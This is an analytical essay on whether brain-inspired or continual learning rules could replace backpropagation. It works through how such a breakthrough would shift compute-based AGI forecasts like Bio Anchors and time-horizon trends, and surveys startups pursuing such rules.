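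Commercial products can start with narrower tasks. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes a continual learning feature that MVTec developed to help machine-vision software adapt when production conditions change. Baseten argues that the cost of continual learning rises as the learning becomes more general, which is consistent with continual learning appearing in factories before general-purpose assistants.

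### Do local rules have an advantage here?

A local rule could suit a robot or a phone because it could change weights as events happen, without storing activity for a backward pass. Innocenti lists online and continual learning among the suggested benefits of predictive coding, but notes that its claimed advantages over backpropagation have not appeared consistently. The best reason to expect an advantage is still prospective configuration, which can correct one prediction with less damage to another.

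A local learning rule doesn't prevent forgetting by itself. The zebra network has only one layer, so backpropagation is already local there. Each weight changes in proportion to its own input times the error in the score, and a synapse could have access to both, yet the network still forgot. Forgetting happens because different skills share the same weights, however the errors reach them.

Tandon and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct comparison, using models with 760 million parameters. In an earlier method of training on the context, each layer has its own small task, and errors stop at that layer. Tandon and colleagues replaced these tasks with the usual next-token prediction and backpropagated the errors from the end of the network.

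| What changes as the model reads | Loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.827 |
| Each layer learns from its own task (simplified version) | 2.819 |
| Layers learn from errors at the end of the network | 2.806 |

Local learning achieved about 40% of the improvement that backpropagation did. The change of objective may explain part of the difference, and the test measures prediction over a short context and does not test whether the model forgets old tasks. Still, the result suggests that learning after deployment benefits from detailed error signals much as pre-training does.

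Behrouz and colleagues compared simpler local rules for updating a model's short-term memory, using 1.3-billion-parameter models already trained with backpropagation. RetNet, whose memory follows a Hebbian rule, had a perplexity of 18.9 on Wikipedia text (lower is better). DeltaNet, which stores only the difference between the predicted and actual values, scored 18.6, compared with 17.9 for a transformer and 14.4 for Hope. The four designs differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules, but it gives no sign that the simplest brain-like rule is best.

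Replay, stiffening, gating and sparse updates also work with backpropagation. The goal of continual learning is therefore a good reason to study the brain's memory systems, but so far a much weaker reason to replace backpropagation.

### Could a language model become a real continual learner?

In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes (2026) argues that longer contexts and better notes won't be enough for "real" continual learning. His examples include AlphaZero learning over a million games and a person learning over a 20-year career. Both gain new concepts as well as new facts, and later learning builds on earlier learning. He says no system of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of the expert they could become by 35.

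Byrnes proposes a thought experiment in which a language model is trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given linear algebra textbooks in its context and asked hard questions that go beyond them. He predicts that it would fail. Information in a transformer passes only from earlier layers to later ones, so if a late layer forms a concept of a matrix, the early layers can use it at the next token only through the word the model has just written. The model therefore has to rebuild the whole chain of concepts for each new token, in a fixed number of layers. A student's brain, by contrast, changes over the weeks, so a sentence about eigenvectors that was once gibberish becomes easy to read.

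A commenter on the post replied that written words can convey more to a model than Byrnes allows. The model could write explanations suited to its own early layers, and the stored activity for those words would work much like updated weights. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write such explanations and find them again. The commenter agreed that current models are bad at this, but thought further scaling might produce the ability. The commenter also doubted that automating AI research requires learning as deep as inventing linear algebra did, since AI systems already know the relevant fields.

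People also disagree about how much on-the-job learning matters economically. Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that businesses were slow to adopt AI outside coding because models lacked necessary capabilities, and cited Byrnes's observation that skilled immigrants fit into an economy immediately. Continual learning is plausibly what was missing, but a worker who already knew almost everything that has been written down would need less of it than an immigrant does.

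Byrnes's argument is strongest against models with frozen weights and applies much less directly to test-time training, which changes the weights. Another commenter pointed to Doc-to-LoRA, a February 2026 method from Sakana AI in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a small set of extra weights for the language model. Byrnes replied that this still isn't what he means by real continual learning. He believes that developers can't turn language models into real continual learners, but he doesn't argue for this in the post.

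Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, though a laboratory could. The most useful version would compare a frozen model that keeps notes with one that also updates its weights. If both failed, Byrnes's broader claim would look much stronger. But that result still wouldn't count against backpropagation, because he expects the eventual continual learner to be ordinary code that may well use gradient descent.

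### How fast could ten thousand copies learn?

Many copies of a software system can work at once. If 10,000 copies each work a 40-hour week, together they gather 400,000 hours of experience that week, or 200 working years at 2,000 hours per year.

The compute for learning from all this is manageable. If each copy reads and writes 50,000 tokens an hour, a week's experience across all copies comes to 20 billion tokens. If the model uses 100 billion weights for each token, one pass of training at 6 FLOP per weight per token takes 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. Fifty AI chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, could do this in a week. Replaying nine old tokens for every new one would take 500 chips. Without replay, one chip could learn from a single 5,000-token interaction in about eight seconds.

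Letting every copy keep its own changes is harder. In one of Tandon and colleagues' models, 88 million of the 760 million weights change as it processes text. The same proportion of a model with 100 billion weights would need about 23 gigabytes of storage per copy, or 230 terabytes for all ten thousand. Running many users' requests through one set of weights also saves money, and this is harder to do when each user's weights are different.

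Whether the copies can share what they learn depends on how often they merge. If they all start with the same weights, each calculates a gradient from its own experience, and they average the gradients before any weights change, the result is the same as training one model on the whole batch. Developers already use this method to spread a training run over many chips. Merging is harder when the copies have learned separately for a while. Suppose two copies of the zebra network start with both weights at zero, and one trains only on zebras and the other only on tigers. Averaging their weights gives zebras a score of 0.5 and tigers 0.25. If the copies keep training on their own animals and merging again, the scores reach 0.98 for zebras and 0.01 for tigers after 20 merges.

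Frequent merging therefore works in a very small network, but nobody seems to have shown that it works for thousands of language-model agents doing different jobs for months. Frequent merging would also make the model in use always slightly different from the one its developer had tested, which would complicate applying laws that regulate models at release. If customers allowed it, developers could collect the copies' records and train one model on them instead of merging weights.

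Two hundred working years is an upper limit even with perfect merging, because the copies would often learn the same things. If 1% of what each copy learned in a week was unique and the rest was common to all of them, together they would gain about 4,000 hours of distinct experience, or two working years. That is still about 100 times as fast as one person learns on the job.

Some learning also has to happen in order. With weekly merges, a lesson from one copy can't help the others until the following week, so the copies have only 52 chances a year to build on each other's discoveries. In an earlier post, *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes judged it highly unlikely that a brain-like system would be unable to combine parallel experiences at all and would need tens of thousands of hours controlling a real robot, which would make its training slow however fast its chips were.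 He thought such a system could learn mostly from videos, books and simulations, which developers can speed up. A job where the results of a decision take six months to arrive is harder to speed up, and even ten thousand copies would wait six months for their first results.

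## How would a breakthrough change compute-based forecasts?

Many forecasters predict when advanced AI will arrive by estimating how much computing power its training will take and when developers will have that much. A learning rule that cut the compute needed would bring the forecast date forward. The size of the shift would depend on how much compute the rule saved and how fast the supply of compute was already growing.

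### Where data enters Bio Anchors

The best-known forecast of this kind is Bio Anchors. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when a developer could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning a model whose copies would together affect the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Most of the forecast rests on this formula:

Training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

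F is the compute the model uses per subjective second. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. H is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. P is the number of parameters. The last term, K·P^α, is the number of samples the model needs, each H subjective seconds long. Cotra estimated K and α from theory and from experiments with existing neural networks.

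Horizon length (H) depends a lot on the task. Feedback on a next-word prediction arrives almost immediately, but feedback on running a company may take years. Cotra's central estimates were 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second for F and 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters for P, while H could range from a second to several years.

In the formula, a learning rule affects the total mainly through the number of samples. Halving K halves the total. Lowering α has a larger effect because P is so large. With 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, lowering α by 0.1 cuts the number of samples 28-fold. A rule that uses c times as much compute on each sample multiplies the total by c.

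Cotra gave weight to six "anchors", each of which compares training with something in biology. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a summary by a research organisation that tracks AI trends, gives these figures:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles one person growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Samples last up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
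| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, and samples that last years | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Samples last from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Samples last from 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the work of every nervous system since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are too low.

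The lifetime anchor is the most relevant to brain-inspired learning. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and a person takes about 10⁹ seconds (32 years) to become fully productive, the brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. Cotra raised this estimate about a thousandfold, partly because AI systems already needed far more experience than people do. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II, had trained for 10,000 lifetimes. Cotra then gave less weight to amounts of compute that companies could already afford, which raised the median to about 10²⁸ FLOP.

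Dividing the other medians by F shows that the short-horizon anchor allows for about 10 million lifetimes of experience and the long-horizon anchor for about a trillion. A rule that learned as much from each second of experience as a person does would therefore remove nearly all of the difference between these anchors and the original 10²⁴. Cotra knew of no plausible way to get such an improvement quickly.

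Byrnes objected in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* that this reasoning doesn't apply to an algorithm nobody has found. No company could have used such an algorithm, however little it cost to train with, and the data needs of today's networks are a poor guide to those of a very different learner. He also thought that part of the thousandfold increase counted the same inefficiency twice. By his estimate, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would draw about 200 kilowatts, while a brain runs on about 20 watts, so the FLOP figure already implies that chips are 10,000 times less energy-efficient than brains.

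Training runs have since passed the anchor. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for the language model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times the original lifetime figure. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year from 2020 to 2025, matching that run with 2020 algorithms would have taken about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is more than Cotra's adjusted median. AI hasn't yet had effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, so a lifetime's worth of compute isn't enough with today's methods. It would be enough only if someone found a different learning method.

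### The number that moved the forecast

Cotra's Bio Anchors report gave a median date of 2052, which now looks late. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) attributes most of the error to underestimating the growth of effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Alexander relies on John Crox's 2025 review, which checked the model's assumptions against Epoch AI's data. Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold each year, but it grew 10.7-fold. About three-quarters of the difference (on a logarithmic scale) came from algorithms, which became 3 times as efficient each year instead of the expected 1.3 times.

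Alexander puts the gap between the AI of 2020 and artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, at about twelve orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Closing it would take 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth, until 2042, or 12 years at 10.7-fold growth, until 2032. When Crox made the full calculation with a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, the date moved from 2043 to 2030.

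Cotra based the estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 network halved every 16 months. Later research found much faster progress on harder tasks. Cotra also assumed that progress would be slower for transformative AI than for a narrow benchmark, and acknowledged having researched this part of the model least.

A better learning rule would count as algorithmic progress, so it would enter the forecast through the estimate that Cotra got most wrong. But the forecast date moved by more than a decade without a breakthrough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had argued that a new paradigm would make the model's calculations irrelevant, but Alexander found no new paradigm up to early 2026. The corrected date of 2030 matches current opinion, but this is a weak test of the forecast because AGI hasn't arrived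 and the people who hold that opinion have been watching the same trends.

### Extrapolating compute or extrapolating tasks

Newer estimates of algorithmic progress are often higher still, and very uncertain. Three collected in Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) range from about 3-fold to 4-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives 16-fold to 60-fold, but that is the yearly reduction in compute needed to match a capability an earlier model had already reached. Catching up can be easier than advancing the frontier, because developers can train a new model on a stronger model's output.

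Some of what looks like steady invention may come from a few changes that save more compute at larger scales. Epoch AI cites experiments that compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of language network. For the same performance, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Direct feedback alignment, by contrast, fell further behind backpropagation as compute grew. A small test of a new learning rule could therefore give a badly wrong estimate of how much compute it would save in a frontier training run.

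Forecasts based on task length don't require an estimate of how much compute AGI needs. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long tasks take skilled people and finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds about half the time. Forecasters extend the trend in this "time horizon" until it reaches a length they think would matter. According to Alexander, the best systems were approaching a horizon of a full day by early 2026. The AI Futures team, a forecasting group, guessed that AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously speed up its own improvement.

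If the horizon is one eight-hour day and doubles every five months, it would reach a working month after about 22 months. This calculation has no term for k or c, because the trend already includes the effects of past breakthroughs, and a new one would appear only when the measured horizon jumped. We can estimate the jump by assuming that effective compute grows 15-fold a year and that the horizon depends only on effective compute. A tenfold reduction in the compute needed would then equal ten months of growth, or two doublings, and raise the horizon from one day to about four.

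The horizon depends on other things too. Alexander notes that it began growing faster around 2024, when models started using more compute while working on an answer. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) shows a similar change in an index that combines many capability tests. The index has risen 14 points a year since the first of these reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for other models. A rule that let an AI system learn on the job might also lengthen its horizon a lot without saving any training compute, and a forecast based on effective compute would not account for this.

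### From a saving to a date

A rule with a data gain of k and a compute multiplier of c changes total training compute by a factor of c/k, so k = 1,000 and c = 1 would cut it a thousandfold. Under the Chinchilla formula, this holds even if developers can choose a different model size. If every token is worth k ordinary tokens at every scale, the model size that reaches a given loss with the least compute stays the same, and the model needs 1/k as much text.

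To turn this into time, suppose that AGI needs R units of effective compute, that the largest training runs have E, and that E grows by a factor of g each year. AGI arrives after t years, when E·g^t = R, so

t = ln(R/E) / ln(g)

With the new rule, each FLOP does the work of k/c old ones, which has the same effect as dividing R by k/c. The wait gets shorter by

Δt = ln(k/c) / ln(g)

R has dropped out, so the shift doesn't depend on how much compute AGI needs. This is useful because the median estimates of that compute in Bio Anchors alone span 13 orders of magnitude.

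| Growth each year | g | Years saved by a tenfold saving | Years saved by a thousandfold saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute flat, algorithms 3-fold | 3 | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| Cotra's 2020 expectation | 3.6 | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| Compute 2.5-fold, algorithms 3-fold | 7.5 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Compute 4-fold, algorithms 3-fold | 12 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| Compute 5-fold, algorithms 3-fold | 15 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Compute 5-fold, algorithms 10-fold | 50 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

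The last row uses Epoch AI's current figures, which are 5-fold annual growth in training compute and a best guess of 10-fold annual improvement in algorithms. At these rates, a tenfold saving equals about seven months of progress. Uncertainty about the algorithmic rate alone gives a range of five months to a year.

These shifts are small because the supply is growing so fast. A tenfold saving brings the forecast forward by the time it would have taken to get the same factor by buying more chips and improving algorithms in ordinary ways. If that would have taken seven months, the forecast date is seven months earlier. If growth slows, the same breakthrough saves more time.

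Growth in training compute may well slow. According to Epoch AI's trends page, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about 6-fold in 2023. Training runs can grow faster than that only by lasting longer or using a larger share of the world's chips, and neither can continue indefinitely. Algorithmic progress might also slow if much of it depends on larger runs. Epoch AI's article on software progress reports that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

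Where data is plentiful, a rule with k = 10 and c = 100 would shift the forecast by zero, because nobody would have to use it. The formula gives a negative number in this case, which wrongly implies that the discovery would delay AGI. No saving, however large, can bring AGI forward to a date before developers start using the rule.

Forecasters can also easily count a breakthrough twice, because g already includes the gains from past ones, such as the transformer. If algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, they become about ten times as efficient in two years. A tenfold saving from a new learning rule might just be the next two years of that progress. If so, the forecast shouldn't change, because only a gain beyond the usual trend should move the date.

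### When data runs out before compute

Compute-based forecasts assume that compute is the limit. A learning rule that needs less data but more compute would not change such a forecast, but it could matter a great deal for robots, or for any job where experience is slow or expensive to collect.

Let p be the cost of collecting one example, and q the cost of the compute that backpropagation uses to learn from it. A new rule is cheaper overall if

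(p + c·q) / k < p + q

With k = 10 and c = 100, this holds whenever collecting an example costs more than ten times as much as the compute for it. Web text costs very little to collect, so the rule would waste money there. Robot practice costs much more. Suppose a skill takes 10 million hours of practice, and each hour costs $20 in wear and supervision and 50 cents in compute to learn from it. A thousand robots can each practise for 5,000 hours a year.

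| | Backpropagation | Rule with k = 10 and c = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of practice | 10 million | 1 million |
| Time to collect them | 2 years | 10 weeks |
| Cost of practice | $200 million | $20 million |
| Cost of compute | $5 million | $50 million |
| Total cost | $205 million | $70 million |

The rule uses ten times as much compute but still saves almost two years, and that saving does not depend on g. Repeated passes and ensembles would also reduce the practice that backpropagation needs, so the new rule would have to beat backpropagation with those methods.

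Long projects take the most compute per sample. With Cotra's central value for F, one sample with a one-year horizon takes about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly the compute used to train GPT-3. Even with many copies working in parallel, each round of projects would take a year, so a learning rule that needed fewer samples could save both compute and time.

How much this delays automation is less clear. The LessWrong post on the data gap argues that AI could automate jobs quickly even if it stayed 100 times less data-efficient than people, because once a model has learned a job, another copy needs only the compute to run it. People would keep an advantage where collecting the data costs more than the wages saved, or where the work changes faster than developers can retrain a model. One commenter expects larger language models to reach AGI without a breakthrough but still learn deep skills slowly, which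 would delay superintelligence. The post also discusses Yarrow Bouchard, who takes the gap as a sign that AGI isn't close, since nobody knows how to close it.

The post's argument is more convincing for work that leaves plenty of records, such as programming, but Bouchard's view is more plausible for jobs in which few people have ever repeated a task.

### Could one gaming GPU be enough?

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that human-level AI will need about one consumer gaming GPU, even to train from scratch, and a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. Google's PaLM, a large model from that year, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so his guess implies about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is 200,000 times less than Grok 4 took. A GPU sustaining 10¹⁴ FLOP per second could do that much computation in ten months.

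In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes estimates that signals cross the brain's synapses 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ times a second. A report by Joe Carlsmith had allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal, and Byrnes considers 1 enough. That gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about what a high-end gaming GPU can do. He also estimates that a brain has learned at most 100 billion bits of information, or 12.5 gigabytes, which would fit in the GPU's memory.

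He then expects to save perhaps another factor of 100 in compute by programming the brain's algorithm directly instead of simulating neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers almost instantly, but would take far longer to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying them.

That calculation is for running a trained system. Over the 10⁹ seconds it takes a person to grow up, 10¹⁴ FLOP per second adds up to 10²³ FLOP, which would take one GPU 32 years. Training within a year requires most of the extra factor of 100, which Byrnes says he gives without justification. He also points out that the ratio of training compute to running compute is about seven orders of magnitude lower for brains than extrapolations from language models would suggest, and he has no good explanation for the gap.

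His guess of a 200,000-fold reduction in compute also implies a value for c. A child hears roughly a hundred-thousandth as many words as a frontier model is trained on, so a new algorithm that matched the child would have a k of 100,000. To reduce compute 200,000-fold, it would also need a c of 0.5, which means learning that much more from each word with half the compute backpropagation uses per word. This is only a rough check, because the child and the model also differ in size and sensory input.

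The LessWrong post's counterargument is that training AGI is unlikely to take less than a thousand times the compute that the best consumer GPU can provide. Learning efficiently from little experience seems to require a large model, replay and a lot of imagined practice, all of which use compute. Agents that learn this way have done well in games, but the real world also contains language, physics and other people. According to the post, most ways of closing the data gap will probably need more training compute than frontier systems use today.

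The reply fits existing methods. On real text, the large data savings from tuned backpropagation require a lot of compute, and predictive coding's settling adds even more. Those methods are weaker evidence about an algorithm nobody has discovered, and Byrnes argues that today's relationship between compute and performance won't apply to it. But his figure depends on several guesses in a row. With 100 FLOP per signal and no extra saving, the same calculation gives 10²⁵ FLOP, 4,000 times his implied figure.

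Even 10²⁵ FLOP is a fiftieth of the compute used to train Grok 4. If a brain-like algorithm needed between these amounts, the companies that train frontier models would already have enough compute. The exact figure would then hardly affect the date of AGI, though it would greatly affect how many others could train it.

### Forecasts that leave little room

Some prominent forecasts now place AGI so close that a breakthrough would have little time to change them. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, as Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). By AGI he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) gives the date as 2028, or possibly 2029.

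A thousandfold saving equals 1.8 to 2.8 years of growth at the faster rates in the table, about as long as Hassabis expects to wait. Developers would need to have the rule now to gain that much time. If they first used it in a frontier training run in January 2028, it could bring forward an October 2028 arrival by nine months at most. Hassabis may also be counting on some new ideas already, since 24matins reports that DeepMind still has several technical limits to overcome.

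A breakthrough matters more if AGI takes longer to arrive than these forecasts predict. Suppose physical compute stops growing when AGI still requires 1,000 times more effective compute, and algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling each year. AGI would then be 6.3 years away, or 4.2 years if a breakthrough made algorithms ten times more efficient on top of that trend.

A breakthrough would matter most if current methods can't reach AGI with any amount of compute, as Byrnes believes. The formula doesn't apply in that case, because growth in compute would never have been enough. In 2025, Byrnes guessed that AGI was probably 5 to 25 years away, which is later than Hassabis expects. Byrnes thinks AGI will take far less compute, but his date depends on when someone finds the algorithm.

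## How likely is such a breakthrough, and how fast would it spread?

In 2025, Byrnes guessed that brain-like AGI was probably 5 to 25 years away, though he doesn't claim much precision. Given what researchers could do at the time, he doubted that anyone would build it within five years, but he didn't rule it out because going from the first large language models to GPT-4 took only about five years.

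### What the brain can tell us about the odds

Humans learn a great deal from the amount of data a child gets, so such learning is possible. But this is weak evidence about when anyone will work out how to reproduce it. People have always been able to see birds fly, yet they didn't build aeroplanes until the twentieth century.

Byrnes also argues that the brain's method must be fairly simple, because it has to fit in the genome. But the genome's 750 megabytes could hold nearly 19 million lines of code at 40 bytes per line. Only part of the genome concerns the brain, so the brain's design must be smaller than that, but it could still be complicated enough to take many decades to work out.

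Neuroscientists have already spent decades on this problem. Byrnes describes the cortex as about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and says there are dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do. The simulations that support these theories are toy models. He sees this as a sign that something important is still undiscovered, but it's also a sign that the problem is hard.

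In 2021, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the brain's mysterious efficiency is weak evidence that AGI is far off. Evolution tends to produce intricate, efficient designs whether or not a cruder one would work. If a simple network ten times the size of a brain were enough for AGI, the brain would look just as mysterious as it does.

Kokotajlo compared AGI with flight. The inventors of the aeroplane didn't know how birds soar for so long without flapping, but this didn't matter much. Planes arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle in power for their weight. A good argument for a long delay would have to show that AGI needs some particular property of the brain, and that developers won't work it out soon after they can train brain-sized networks for a human lifetime. Kokotajlo thought data efficiency was one of the better candidates, but wasn't convinced.

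To show that a powerful enough engine makes aircraft design easy, he sketched a crude aircraft as one of his examples. He then learned that its low centre of gravity wouldn't keep it stable. He later wrote that the mistake made him take more seriously the idea that AI is missing important insights.

Kokotajlo's argument is a reason to expect AGI sooner, but it doesn't make a brain-inspired learning rule more likely, because AGI may not need the brain's rule, just as planes didn't need to flap their wings.

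### How often does AI change its methods?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander tried to estimate the odds from the history of AI. He argued that AGI could arrive soon even if it needs a new method, because recent changes of method came only years apart. His examples include modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and models that reason before answering in 2024.

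Alexander relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. Suppose the last breakthrough of a certain size came T years ago, and today is a random point in the wait for the next one. The chance that the next one comes within t years is then

P = t / (t + T)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so Alexander's formula gives a 25% chance of an equally important discovery within three years and a 50% chance within nine. But none of his recent landmarks replaced backpropagation. The table lists his figures for the transformer and deep learning, along with results from the same formula for two older dates that are more relevant to a new learning rule.

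| Starting point | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 36% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 24% |
| Backpropagation becomes prominent, 1986 | 40 | 13 years | 40 years | 11% |
| Hebb's proposal about synapses, 1949 | 77 | 26 years | 77 years | 6% |

A starting estimate of 6% to 11% seems better than Alexander's 24% to 36% for the chance of a replacement for backpropagation within five years. A replacement that also needed far less data would be even less likely. But far more people work on AI now than in 1986. Alexander thinks this growth will more than make up for the easiest discoveries having already been made, so he expects the next breakthrough sooner than Lindy's law implies.

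The history of optimisers is discouraging. Researchers have proposed many replacements for Adam since it appeared in 2014, often with impressive results in their own tests, but Adam and its variant AdamW remained the usual choice for about a decade. Muon's success in the Slowrun contest shows that a newer optimiser can do better, but Muon still uses gradients from backpropagation.

Byrnes accepts that sudden, large jumps are rare in technologies that could make a lot of money. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, Bitcoin and arguably the nuclear chain reaction. Suitcases and bats are poor comparisons for AI because nobody was spending billions of dollars a year to improve them. The chain reaction is a better comparison because it depended on physics that nobody had known until shortly before, and some unknown fact about learning could be holding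 back AI in the same way.

### From first promise to superintelligence

Byrnes guesses that once a brain-like system does something impressive that language models can't, getting to superintelligence will take 0 to 30 person-years of research, and he expects this to take at most two calendar years. By superintelligence, he means AI that can figure things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. He contrasts his research estimate with the millions of person-years that the *AI 2027* scenario allows for the same gap.

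Byrnes's reason is that language models get a head start from imitating human writing, while a brain-like system would have to learn from scratch. Most of the obstacles would therefore come before it did anything useful. AlphaZero, for example, took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled player and little more to become far better than any human. Byrnes also can't think of anything that would stop a system at human level but not earlier.

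The most detailed reply to this came from a commenter who expects the first working version to be inefficient, perhaps needing 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime. Closing that gap would take time. Somebody with a large cluster would have a system that could automate much of AI research over a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. A simple core also doesn't guarantee fast progress. The commenter thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet they took many years to develop.

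The commenter also questioned the lesson from AlphaZero. A related Go program seemed to improve by two to four standard deviations of human skill for each tenfold increase in compute, so going from a skilled player to far beyond the best human would take roughly 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI in general, the commenter expects slower improvement near the top of the human range, about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. At that rate, the same improvement of 5.5 standard deviations would take nearly 40,000 times as much compute.

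How long the climb takes depends on how much compute the first human-level system needs, and the disagreement about the last stretch is largely about that figure. Byrnes measures his thousandfold saving against GPT-4, whose training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so his guess implies about 2 × 10²² FLOP for a human-level system. (Measuring it against the smaller PaLM gives the lower figure of 2.5 × 10²¹.) A 40,000-fold increase from 2 × 10²² would end at 8 × 10²⁶, about 1.6 times what Grok 4's training used, so the largest developers could probably cover the whole climb with existing data centres. If the first human-level system needs 10²⁶ FLOP instead, the climb would end at 4 × 10³⁰ and take about four years, with effective compute growing 15-fold a year.

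Another commenter argued that evolution works by small improvements, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful when it appeared, and partial copies should be useful too. Byrnes replied that partial copies may be useful, but won't do anything language models can't until the design is nearly complete. A third person pointed out that although inventors improved the steam engine step by step, someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in.

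That is a fair answer to the argument from evolution, but it doesn't support a figure as low as 30 person-years. The estimate depends mostly on Byrnes's belief in a simple core, so people who don't share that belief have little reason to accept the estimate.

### Who is trying, and what have they shown?

Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco lab founded in late 2025, raised $1 billion in October 2026 at a valuation of $6 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports that the company estimates people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models, and that it may try to replace gradient descent. TechCrunch's *This Sequoia-backed lab thinks the brain is 'the floor, not the ceiling'* gives its goal as a 1,000-fold improvement. The company's estimate of human data efficiency is close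 to the raw ratio of the words frontier models train on to the words children encounter, which doesn't compare learners at the same level of performance.

*ParallelKittens* (Sul, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which co-founder Ben Spector co-wrote at Stanford, presents software that helps several GPUs work together efficiently, so it isn't evidence about learning rules. Flapping Airplanes has no product yet, and some of its current work is also about using chips more efficiently. Stanciuc reports that the company is writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips, and that co-founder Asher Spector thinks 10% more performance per chip would be extremely valuable. The company could therefore succeed as a business without finding a better learning rule.

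Flourish studies the brain more directly, mapping real neurons and their connections in search of its "core algorithm". The company raised $500 million in June 2026, about a fifth of it from Jeff Bezos, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). In its pitch to Bezos, which Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'* reproduces from Wired, Flourish promised a system that would match the brain's computing capacity, learning efficiency and power budget.

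Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish* (2026) gives the power target as 20 to 50 watts, but notes that Flourish had not yet shown a working system that met its ambitions. Chowdhry reports in *Flourish* that co-founder Thomas Reardon says the company has already built models that learn continually, but no published test shows how much they learn or forget. Meeting the power target would not by itself reduce the data a model needs, since a chip can use less energy per calculation while the model trains on just as many examples.

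Other companies are exploring related ideas. Adaption Labs, which Sara Hooker co-founded after describing the hardware lottery, is investigating learning without gradients, according to Fortune (2026). Sakana AI (2026), a Japanese lab, has set up a group to look for alternatives to scaling up transformers.

This money makes a discovery more likely because it lets more people work on the problem full time. The valuations are much weaker evidence that a discovery is likely. An investor could reasonably value a startup at $6 billion if they saw a 1% chance of it becoming a $600 billion company. Sequoia Capital, which backed Flapping Airplanes, argues for research bets that may take five to ten years to pay off.

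### Could AI find the rule?

Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, as an example of a problem that money might not solve. It had a $1 million prize, and he wasn't sure that even billions of dollars would have produced a proof. In November 2026, researchers proved it with AI.

The proof also makes another of Byrnes's predictions look doubtful. He expected language models to help find a new AI method only as tools for human researchers, like search engines and programming libraries. AI that can help settle one of the most famous problems in mathematics might contribute much more. The proof doesn't affect his second answer, that he is mainly worried about what happens after the discovery, whoever makes it.

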